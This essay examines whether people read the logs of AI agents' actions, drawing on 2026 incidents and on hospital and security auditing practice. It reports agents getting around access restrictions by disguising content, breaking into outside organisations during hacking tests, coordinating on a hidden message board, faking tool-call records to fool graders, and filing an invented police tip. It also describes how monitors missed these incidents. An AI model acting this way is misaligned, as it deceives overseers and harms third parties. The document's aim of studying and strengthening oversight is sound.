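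According to Tarre, the monitor finishes its review within 30 minutes of the end of a session. This is fast enough to catch a pattern before it spreads to other sessions, but too late to stop the action, which may have happened hours earlier in a long session. How soon a person then opens the case isn't public. OpenAI would like to shorten the delay and perhaps eventually check actions before they happen.

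OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in real work. The monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. That is encouraging, but employees report what they notice, and those cases are probably the easiest to find. The monitor's perfect score in a test where agents tried to sabotage code is weaker evidence, because OpenAI considers that task easier for the monitor in several respects.

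In one case, a log entry led OpenAI to change an agent's instructions. The agent had received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and built a piece of code in small steps so that no single step would look wrong, before turning to a method that respected the restriction. Investigators found that OpenAI's instructions had encouraged this behavior and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. OpenAI could tell that this first fix was only partly successful because its monitor was still running.

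METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and learned, partly from incidents that OpenAI shared, that the model sometimes cheated and concealed its misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's extensive internal monitoring had caught these incidents, and took this as a sign that the company would also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. That inference is only moderately strong, because misbehaviour that shows openly in the record of a model's actions is the easiest kind to catch. A monitor could find all of it and still miss a model that hid its intentions well.

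METR also credits OpenAI for not training its models against their written reasoning, because such training could teach them to hide misconduct from whoever reads the log. A developer who finds misconduct in a log therefore has reason not to train against the reasoning that revealed it, and can avoid the problem by rewriting the agent's instructions, as OpenAI did.

### Comparing the systems

"Not published" in this table means that the accounts described here give no figure. The organisation may still have one.

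| System | How often the check is set aside | Review coverage | Time to review | What changed as a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Health Record, central agency, 2018–19 | About 0.1% of accesses | Agency asked about every use; share judged not published | Not published | No possible breach passed to the regulator by the time of the audit |
| My Health Record, clinics and pharmacies, 2022 | 2,443 uses; rate not published | Under 13% of respondents review access logs; share of uses not published | Not published | Some looked again at past uses after the survey |
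| Porto hospital, genetic reports, 2009–12 | 84% of accesses | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Claude Code, 2026 | 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts off | Not published | Not published | Automatic mode became the default on some plans |
| Cloudflare, March–April 2026 | 0.6% of merge requests | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| OpenAI's internal coding agents, to March 2026 | Not published | Software reads over 99.9% of traffic; share read by people not published | Software within 30 minutes; people not published | Agent's instructions rewritten, related safeguards updated |

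The rates in the second column can't be ranked because each has a different denominator. One session in bypass mode may contain more unchecked actions than Cloudflare's engineers forced through in a month. Unlike the other changes in the last column, the change to Claude Code came from usage statistics and tests, and didn't require anyone to read individual bypasses.

Most of the empty cells are under coverage and time, the figures that would show whether anyone reads the log. Teams could say they don't read it because there is too much of it, so the next table estimates how much review work there would be. It uses two assumptions about the time per entry: five minutes, which is enough for a simple override with a well-kept log, and 45 minutes, the median in Kohgadai's survey for a thorough investigation of a security alert.

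| Log | Entries a month | Hours at 5 minutes each | Hours at 45 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porto hospital, overrides | 70 | 6 | 52 |
| OpenAI, moderate alerts | 200 | 17 | 150 |
| Cloudflare, overrides | 288 | 24 | 216 |
| My Health Record in 2022, all providers | 546 | 46 | 410 |

At Cloudflare, reading every override would take between one and two full-time people at the slower pace, or one engineer about an hour a day at the quicker pace. The Australian total is spread over thousands of clinics, pharmacies and hospitals, most of which would have an entry or two a year. Lack of time is a poor explanation for leaving these logs unread. More likely, nobody is assigned to read them, or nobody expects to find anything.

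At a company whose developers often use bypass mode, people can review the decisions to turn the prompts off, but only software can read everything the agents then do. Suppose 40 developers each start one bypass session every working day, and the agent takes 300 actions in each. At five minutes per item, a person could review the month's 880 or so overrides in about 73 hours, but would need about 22,000 hours to review the 264,000 actions those overrides let through.

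## Incidents of 2026 in which agents' actions were recorded but found late

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In October Anthropic disclosed that another of its agents had sent a police department an invented witness account. Both companies had records of what the agents did, but most of these went unread for weeks or months.

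The break-ins happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer gives a model practice targets to test how well it can hack. The developers had turned off some of the safeguards found in customers' versions, because these would have hidden what the models could do.

### Anthropic's break-ins: records without a reader

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own evaluation records for signs that its model Claude had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude got into real systems belonging to a total of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

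Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the first day of the search, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It sent notices to the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins and learned of them only because Anthropic had kept the records and finally read them.

No alarm had gone off in the meantime. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its work on agent monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Another company, Irregular, had built the environments, and Anthropic thinks both companies could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Perhaps each assumed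 the other was doing it, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

A reader wouldn't have needed much expertise to see that something was wrong. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious software would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. In four other runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so someone who read one while it was still in progress might have limited the damage.

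Sampling was unlikely to find these six runs, which were about one in 23,500 of those searched. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its samples, but if it had read a random 10% of runs, it would have had a 47% chance of opening at least one of the six (1 − 0.9⁶). Its chance of opening at least one from each incident would have been about 0.3%, because two of the incidents happened in a single run each.

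### What the first search missed

The July search missed an incident too. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found another batch of runs that had internet access. One contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's September assessment of the incidents, there were so many transcripts, and the company wanted to disclose so quickly, that it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones in the first search, and the agent had not found that batch.

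Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Reading the flagged transcripts at five minutes each would have taken people about 770,000 hours, so a search on this scale requires software.

The second reading also changed Anthropic's conclusion. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behaviour departs from what people intend. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, and in its written reasoning it repeatedly called the environment a simulation. By September Anthropic had rerun the models from various points in the stored transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking even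 when the changes made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that Anthropic itself had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents disclosed in July. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The monitors that block actions live reliably caught such behaviour. This supports hiding the agent's explanations from automated monitors, although three incidents are too few to settle the matter.

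After the incidents, Anthropic deployed software that blocks attempts to probe or leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its agents. It also asked outside testers to monitor their evaluations continuously and end any run that exceeds its permitted scope.

More flags won't help if people wrongly dismiss them, as had already happened elsewhere at Anthropic. The company uses software to flag faulty training environments, such as those where a model can earn a reward by cheating. By spring 2026, problems were arising faster than staff could judge and fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

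### OpenAI's break-in: alerts that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had more warning than Anthropic. Its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, while working on a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym. Agents had been leaving messages for one another on an internal server since May, although they were supposed to work separately. The dates in this table come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

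| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first message on the server | No response reported |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access; no response reported |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | A security tool raised an alert; responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
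| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | After a second alert, responders found that the server was compromised, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | Hacking evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | No alert reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No alert reported |
| 17 July | | Contacted Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in the day before, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
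| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | A third alert, at 12:03 UTC; responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | Found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two incidents were probably connected |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The system had recorded the activity, a tool had flagged it, and people had investigated and correctly identified the source, but they decided to let the run continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the agents were taking a hacking test, so signs of hacking had an apparently innocent explanation. Security analysts face the same difficulty with benign triggers.

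A team saw the agents' messages in May, and responders found the message board in June. But when the server failed in July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. They treated the problem as a compromised server, repaired it and let the evaluations resume. The agents had a new message board by the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, also points to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

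By March, OpenAI's monitoring software covered nearly all the traffic of its internal coding agents, but the company had focused on coding rather than research runs such as ExploitGym, which left a gap in coverage. A team could likewise report 99.9% coverage of the agents it monitors while other agents run unmonitored.

OpenAI has since extended the software to training and evaluations, and says the current version would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made the assessment after studying the incident, and an earlier alert had reached staff without stopping the run.

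The new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more. The software pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. A 30-minute limit would have expired well before then, though responders would still have needed to work out which runs to pause. The limit might not have helped on 27 June, when staff believed they understood what was happening.

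### What outsiders could establish

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials its agents had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face's own investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's server. Connecting the two incidents required records from both companies.

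Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

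Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its own investigation. The report therefore confirms much of what the agents did, but not when people noticed or how they responded. The evidence for that comes from OpenAI's own account.

Even with full cooperation, the records were hard to read. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct approximate ones. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of what the agent had done. An override log with a time on every entry would be much easier to use.

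The researchers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used an estimated $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

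About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had faked, so the records themselves were not always accurate. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The fakes were meant to fool the software that the agents expected to score their work. Wijk and colleagues found fakes that were small, obvious tests, and they might have missed more careful ones.

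OpenAI's report seems to contradict this. It says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that reach its graders or monitors. Perhaps the graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts the researchers received, but neither report resolves the conflict. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication. Until somebody explains the difference, it is safest to assume that an agent can sometimes falsify what a reader sees, which is another reason to keep a record the agent cannot alter.

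### The false police tip

In the third case, which involved no break-in, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade the model to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

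On 18 July the model filled in the tip form on a page about an unsolved murder. Writing as a possible witness, it claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description.

Anthropic had a record of the run and the police had the tip, but Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police department's notification email had gone to spam, so the tip never reached an investigator. That was lucky, because a detective who believed it could have spent days looking for a nonexistent witness.

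The evidence for the dates is uneven. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, confirms that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic deliberately left the organisations unnamed. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police confirmed the July submission and criticised the company for taking two months to report it. The date of discovery comes from press coverage. It is unclear whether any monitor covered the run, or what led somebody to read the record in September.

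Anthropic had finished searching 481 million transcripts by 9 September, but it is unclear whether they included this run. Even if they did, the first pass looked for signs of internet access, which a model assigned to visit web pages would have left in every run. The second pass was meant to find break-ins, and the model's polite message to the police didn't resemble one. A team that searches its old records after one incident may learn very little about other kinds of incident.

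In other cases in the October disclosure, agents exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic says it notified all of those agencies. It considers these actions much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal impact. Still, it turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

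### Why the records waited

This table shows the delay from the harmful action to the day someone at the company realized that its agent was involved, or probably involved. Where the sources give only a month, the delay is a range.

| Incident | Agent acted | Company found out | Delay | What prompted the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January | August | 6 to 8 months | Gathering records for METR |
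| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | 85 to 114 days | OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | An alert about other activity by agents |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | Unclear |

OpenAI had the shortest delay and was the only one of these with a known alert. But that alert was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems, several days after the agents had finished with Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have found out later, perhaps from Hugging Face.

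In the three cases where we know what led to the discovery, nobody found the incident through routine log review. Anthropic checked its records once because a competitor had published an embarrassing disclosure, and again because an outside evaluator was about to receive the transcripts. Outside attention can evidently get old logs read, but a company can't rely on a competitor's incident to prompt a timely review.

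These incidents had different causes and need different remedies. In Anthropic's partner-run evaluations, the main problem was that nobody was reading the logs, which a named person or a monitor could have done. A security tool monitored the network during OpenAI's research runs, but the main effort to monitor agents' reasoning did not cover those runs. On 27 June OpenAI had an alert and people to investigate it, so another monitor might only have sent them a second alert. They needed a rule for when to stop a run, and leaders who knew what earlier responders had found.

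A log of overrides and bypasses alone would have missed some of these actions. Nobody had bypassed a check when Haiku 4.5 sent its tip, because no check covered forms. In Anthropic's break-ins, the internet connection was open by mistake, so the agents got online without triggering a refusal that a log could record. A team that reads only its override logs will learn how people and agents get around existing checks, but not which checks are missing. To find the missing ones, someone or something also has to read a share of the ordinary action trails.

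### What the stored trails made possible

Reading the records late was still much better than having no records. Within four days of starting its search, Anthropic was able to warn organisations that had noticed nothing. The record of the January incident still existed in August, but a company that deleted transcripts after three months would have lost it and probably never have learned of the incident.

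Anthropic also used the trails to test why Claude had behaved as it did. It restarted the model from points in its old transcripts, which allowed it to correct its own first explanation. OpenAI reviewed millions of stored runs from training and evaluations and found that attempts to probe systems outside the assigned task had become more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. OpenAI is now setting thresholds for intervening when such behaviour appears in training.

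Victims' records were also useful. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face discovered the attack without OpenAI's logs but needed OpenAI to learn who was behind it.

Nearly all of these benefits came after the harm. The logs helped reconstruct what had happened, and in OpenAI's case the last alert also helped end an ongoing attack. It is less clear whether reading the logs earlier would have prevented the break-ins, because somebody at OpenAI did read about the agents' activity in June and the run continued.

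### How far the cases apply elsewhere

Case reports leave out harmful actions that nobody has yet found in the logs, so the typical delay could be much longer than these cases suggest. There is also a bias in the other direction, because incidents that a log reader catches within ten minutes rarely become news. The cases therefore can't show how often logs go unread, or how often reading them catches a harmful action.

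Both companies also had resources that few teams could match. Anthropic was able to use its own model to review 9.2 million transcripts. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and put teams from across the company to work on the problem. An online shop with a similar problem would probably have at most one engineer free for a week, and might have kept only the names of the tools its agent used.

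A customer's agent with the usual safeguards and a solvable task should be far less likely to break into another company than the agents in these incidents, which lacked those safeguards. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to attack systems outside their task by more than a hundredfold. Many of the ExploitGym tasks were also impossible to solve as intended, which pushed the agents towards cheating.

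The failures to read logs apply more readily to other deployments, because they had little to do with hacking. Any team can leave a system out of its monitoring, assume that a partner reads the log, or dismiss an odd entry as part of the job. The police tip is probably the closest to everyday use, since it took only a small model, a web form and an incomplete instruction.

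## How a team can get agent trails read and acted on

In several of the 2026 incidents, the company had a usable record that no person or program was reading. A team can appoint a reader, but one person can't read everything a busy team's agents do. The team also has to cut needless overrides, choose which trails people should open, and check that those people notice problems.

### How much there is to read

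Suppose a software company's engineers start 250 agent sessions a day with permission prompts off. The inputs below are all assumptions, and a real team should replace them with its own figures.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Bypassed sessions | 250 a day |
| Time to read an ordinary session | 6 minutes |
| Time to read a flagged session | 10 minutes |
| Sessions that contain serious harm | 1 in 500 |
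| Harmful sessions that the automated reader flags | 90% |
| Harmless sessions that it wrongly flags | 2% |

At six minutes each, reading every session would take 25 hours a day, the work of more than three people. Even six minutes is optimistic. The SHADE-Arena trails that Nagarajan and colleagues used had a median of 27,800 tokens, or perhaps 20,000 words, which would take over an hour to read in full. In six minutes, a reviewer could only read a summary and open the original at the steps that matter.

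An automated reader reduces the work to something one person can do. On an average day, 0.5 sessions contain serious harm, and the reader flags 90% of these, or 0.45 a day. It also flags 2% of the 249.5 harmless sessions, or about five. That makes 5.4 flags a day, about 8% of which involve serious harm, and one person can read them all in 54 minutes.

This result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate.

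| | 2% false alarms | 6% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions flagged per day | 5.4 | 15.4 | 25.4 |
| Share of flags that are real | 8.3% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Time to read the flags | 54 minutes | 2 hours 34 minutes | 4 hours 14 minutes |
| Reading time per harmful session flagged | 2 hours | 5.7 hours | 9.4 hours |

At 10%, people spend nearly five times as long reading flags and find no more harm. In benchmark tests, the better automated readers achieved rates close to the middle column, so a team shouldn't count on 2% until it has measured its own rate.

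### Fixing the checks that people override most

A team can reduce its review work by preventing unnecessary log entries. Hospitals have learned this from software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept them. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* projects that refining 14 alerts and turning off four at another site would remove 32% of the irrelevant ones.

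A high override count shows where to look, but somebody still has to find the fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one alert that was meant for hospital admissions but also fired when an outpatient doctor opened a record. Another asked doctors to verify a patient's medicines before the pharmacists had finished their part. Hospitals can fix such alerts without losing the protection by changing when they appear or who sees them.

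A team should rank its checks by how many of their overrides reviewers judge justified, because a high override count alone doesn't prove that a check is useless. The systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* found that doctors were usually right to override drug-allergy alerts but less often right to override alerts for kidney problems or drug interactions. Inappropriate overrides were associated with more harm from medicines.

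Suppose the company finds that 75 of its 250 daily sessions start with prompts off because the agent asks permission for every package it installs from the company's own approved library. If the company lets those installations through without a prompt, the engineers can leave the other prompts on. The main gain is that every other command in 75 sessions gets its check back. The saving in review time is small, at 1.5 false alarms or 15 minutes a day, so a fix that takes an engineer one day would need 32 working days to pay for itself in reading time alone. (The calculations below keep the original 250 sessions.)

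A careless version of this fix would allow installations from anywhere. The installations would then be riskier but no longer appear in the override log, so reviewers should occasionally read ordinary sessions too.

### Expiry dates and named reviewers

An override should expire automatically. NIST's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, requires systems to remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts automatically after a set period, "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator". The company could apply the same rule to permission prompts, turning them back on when a session ends or after two hours, whichever comes first.

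If half of the 250 sessions needed a renewal and each renewal took 20 seconds, the engineers would together lose about 42 minutes a day. NIST's control is a requirement and provides no measurement of how much harm expiry prevents. Expiry does stop a permission granted for one emergency from covering unrelated work months later. But if the period is too short, engineers will write permanent allow rules to avoid the renewals, so those rules need to expire too, perhaps after 30 days.

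Each override also needs a reviewer, whose name the system enters when it creates the log entry. The reviewer should be someone other than the person who made the override, with a deputy for absences. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* similarly advises teams to log who decided each approval request, why and when, and to pass the request to a second person if the first is unavailable. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI sends moderate-severity alerts to members of two teams, one for safety oversight and one for security incidents.

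Teams may have to add the reviewer's name and verdict to the log themselves. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, found that many studies recorded the agent's reasoning but only a handful recorded human approvals and overrides.

The reviewer must also be able to change the check or permission, or at least know who can. Otherwise they can only record that an override was bad.

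### Explaining routine entries automatically

The reason for a log entry is often recorded elsewhere. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, applied this idea to a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, in which about 12,000 staff opened patient records 4.5 million times. The log showed who had opened which record and when, but not why.

Their software looks for a path through the hospital's database from the patient to the employee who opened the record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointments table connects them, and the software can print that reason beside the log entry. Fabbri and LeFevre call a general pattern like this an explanation template. The path must lead to the employee who opened the record, so Alice's appointment with somebody else would not explain why Dr Dave opened hers.

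Four simple templates explained 90% of the accesses. They covered cases where the patient had an appointment or a visit with the employee, the employee had written a document for the patient, or the employee had opened the record before. Nurses' accesses were harder to explain, because appointments usually name only the doctor. The software therefore inferred that employees who opened the same patients' records worked together, which raised the share explained to over 94%.

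The software can find templates, so nobody has to write them all by hand. It searched six days of data for paths that explained many accesses and found 277 such paths, few enough for an administrator to check. When the researchers searched single days, they found most of the same templates.

To test whether the software would explain almost anything, Fabbri and LeFevre added an equal number of fake accesses that paired random employees with random patients. With suitably narrow working groups, over 90% of the first-time accesses that the software explained were real. But this is an easy test, because an employee who snoops on a colleague or a relative doesn't choose a patient at random.

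The 94% is also less impressive than it looks, because most accesses were repeats, which the employee's earlier access explained. When an employee opened a record for the first time in the log, the templates for appointments, visits and documents explained only 11% of accesses. More data and longer templates raised that to 73%, but also explained more of the fake accesses. Treating repeats as explained is also risky, because it would have cleared nearly all the repeat violations in the hospital trial of email warnings.

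Explanation works less well on entries that already look suspicious. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) examined 8 million accesses, including some that rules had marked as high-risk, for example because the patient was the employee's relative or colleague. Five simple reasons explained only 16% to 43% of the high-risk accesses. Fabbri and Lefevre's *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (2013) added patients' diagnoses as another source of reasons, so that compliance officers would have fewer accesses to review by hand.

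Overrides probably resemble those high-risk accesses more than routine ones. At the software company, a template might link a session to an engineer through a ticket, the record of an assigned task. The explanation could read "Prompts were off while R. Silva worked on ticket 812, and every file the agent changed belongs to that ticket's component." If such templates explained 16% to 43% of the sessions, 142 to 210 would remain each day, or 14 to 21 hours of reading. The company would still need an automated reader, but the explanations could make each session faster to read.

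When hospital staff open a patient's record, a good reason for opening it is usually enough, because opening the record is the act under review. But a good reason for turning off an agent's prompts doesn't justify the 300 actions that may follow. The company's software should therefore look for a separate explanation for each serious action, in records that the agent can't edit, since an agent that can open tickets could create its own excuse.

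### Serious actions and a random sample

Some sessions should be read by a person even if the automated reader doesn't flag them. AWS decides which agent actions need approval in advance based on their impact and whether they can be reversed. A company can apply the same criteria afterwards by having a person read every bypassed session in which the agent deleted live data, moved money, changed permissions or sent something outside the company. If five unflagged sessions a day meet one of these conditions and each takes ten minutes to read, this adds 50 minutes of reading a day.

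Reviewers need specific questions to answer. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 71 tasks had a hidden defect, and in 23 of them participants checked only in general ways, such as asking the agent to "check" its solution. Participants who saw evidence of the defect didn't always recognise it. A reviewer at the company could ask what the agent changed outside its task, and who can now see or do something they couldn't before.

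The company should also read a random sample of the sessions that the automated reader did not flag. Ten a day, at six minutes each, take an hour. After 30 days the reviewers will have read 300. If they find no serious harm, the company can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of unflagged sessions hide any. (If exactly 1% did, the chance of 300 harmless samples in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.)

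A 1% limit is a weak guarantee. About 7,300 sessions go unflagged in 30 days, so 1% would be 73 harmful sessions, while the assumptions imply only one or two. The sample also can't show that the automated reader works. If the reader stopped detecting harm altogether, all 300 samples would still be clean about 55% of the time. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the reviewers would need 3,000 clean samples, which would take 300 days. Raising the false-alarm rate to 10% hardly changes these results, because most sessions still go unflagged.

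The hour is still worthwhile because a random sample can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to look for, such as a polite but false message to the police. Sampling also gives each of an engineer's agent sessions about a 4% chance of being read by a person.

If the reviewers found one harmful session among the 300, the best estimate would be about 24 among the month's unflagged sessions, though the true number could be from one to about 135. The company should then search the stored trails for similar cases rather than wait for the next sample.

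*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives another reason to keep sampling current sessions. In simulations, researchers used people's earlier labels to correct an automated judge, and the estimates had an average error of 0.188 with 600 labels and 0.077 with 4,800. The average error fell to about 0.02 when people labelled a random 12% of the current runs and the researchers adjusted the judge's scores by the errors found in that sample. For the company, labelling 12% would mean reviewing 30 sessions a day, which would take three hours. An error of 0.02 is ten times the assumed rate of serious harm, so the method is better suited to common outcomes, such as whether the agent finished its task.

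A second person should independently read one sampled session a day, which takes another six minutes. For *OpenClawBench* (2026), two people judged whether agents' trails were anomalous and agreed on 118 of 140 (84.3%). They disagreed only about the type of problem in another four, and written rules settled 18 of the 26 disagreements. Disagreements between the company's reviewers would similarly show where they need clearer rules.

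### Planting test entries

Planted test entries can reveal within days what a random sample might not reveal in a year. Airports already run this kind of test on a large scale. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. At the airport in the study, screeners noticed 88% of the added pictures.

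The company needs to test both its automated reader and its reviewers. Testing the automated reader takes none of the reviewers' time, so the company could plant 100 harmful trails a month. If the reader caught 90, its true catch rate for trails of that kind would probably be between 82% and 95%. The tests would also reveal a breakdown quickly, since a reader that normally catches 90% would miss three tests in a row only one time in 1,000.

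The company could test the reviewers by adding one test session a day to the flagged sessions. If they caught 24 of 30, their estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 92%. The automated reader and the reviewers together would then find about 72% of serious harm (0.9 × 0.8), or 11 of the 15 harmful sessions expected in 30 days.

Tests may also improve the reviewers' attention. In later experiments, Becker and colleagues found that planted targets helped mainly because people came to expect that kind of target and looked for its features. Frequently planted targets helped even when people weren't told whether they had found them. Feedback still improved detection, including when targets were planted rarely. In the first experiment, planting raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. One test a day at the company would raise the share of flagged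 sessions with a real or planted problem by a similar amount, from 8% to about 22%.

Unrealistic tests are the main risk. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images, and estimated that 34% of such images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had added the weapon to loose items in a tray, and 8% when it had added it to a bag. Screeners who can recognise a fake may start to look for fakes instead of weapons. The company's best tests would probably be real incidents with the names, dates and file names changed. If each one takes 20 minutes to prepare and 10 to read, a daily test takes half an hour a day.

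### Telling people that somebody read their override

After each reading, the engineer who started the session should get a short note with the reviewer's name, the verdict and any resulting change. Software can send routine notes. A warning email greatly reduced repeat violations in the hospital trial, though nobody seems to have tested such notes on people who bypass agents' checks.

Notes about acceptable overrides matter too, because they show that reviews are happening. If 125 engineers each start two bypassed sessions every working day, the random sample alone would give each engineer about an 84% chance of getting at least one note in a month of 22 working days.

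When an override looks wrong, the note to the engineer should begin with a question, because the engineer may know something the log doesn't show, such as that a manager approved it by phone. If the agent found its own way around a check, the note should go to whoever maintains its instructions and tools, because that person can change them.

### Suspending the right to override

All of this takes reviewers' time every day.

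| Daily task | 2% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Read flagged sessions | 54 minutes | 254 minutes |
| Read five other sessions with serious actions | 50 | 50 |
| Read ten random sessions | 60 | 60 |
| Second reading of one session | 6 | 6 |
| Prepare and read one test | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 200 minutes | 400 minutes |

If the company sets aside four hours a day, its reviewers can keep up at 2% false alarms. At 10% they fall behind by 2 hours 40 minutes every day, and after a week they may start skimming. Agents can easily produce more work than people can check. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites interviews by Lyu and colleagues in which one developer said a week's code had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000, and another described a backlog of proposed changes waiting for review.

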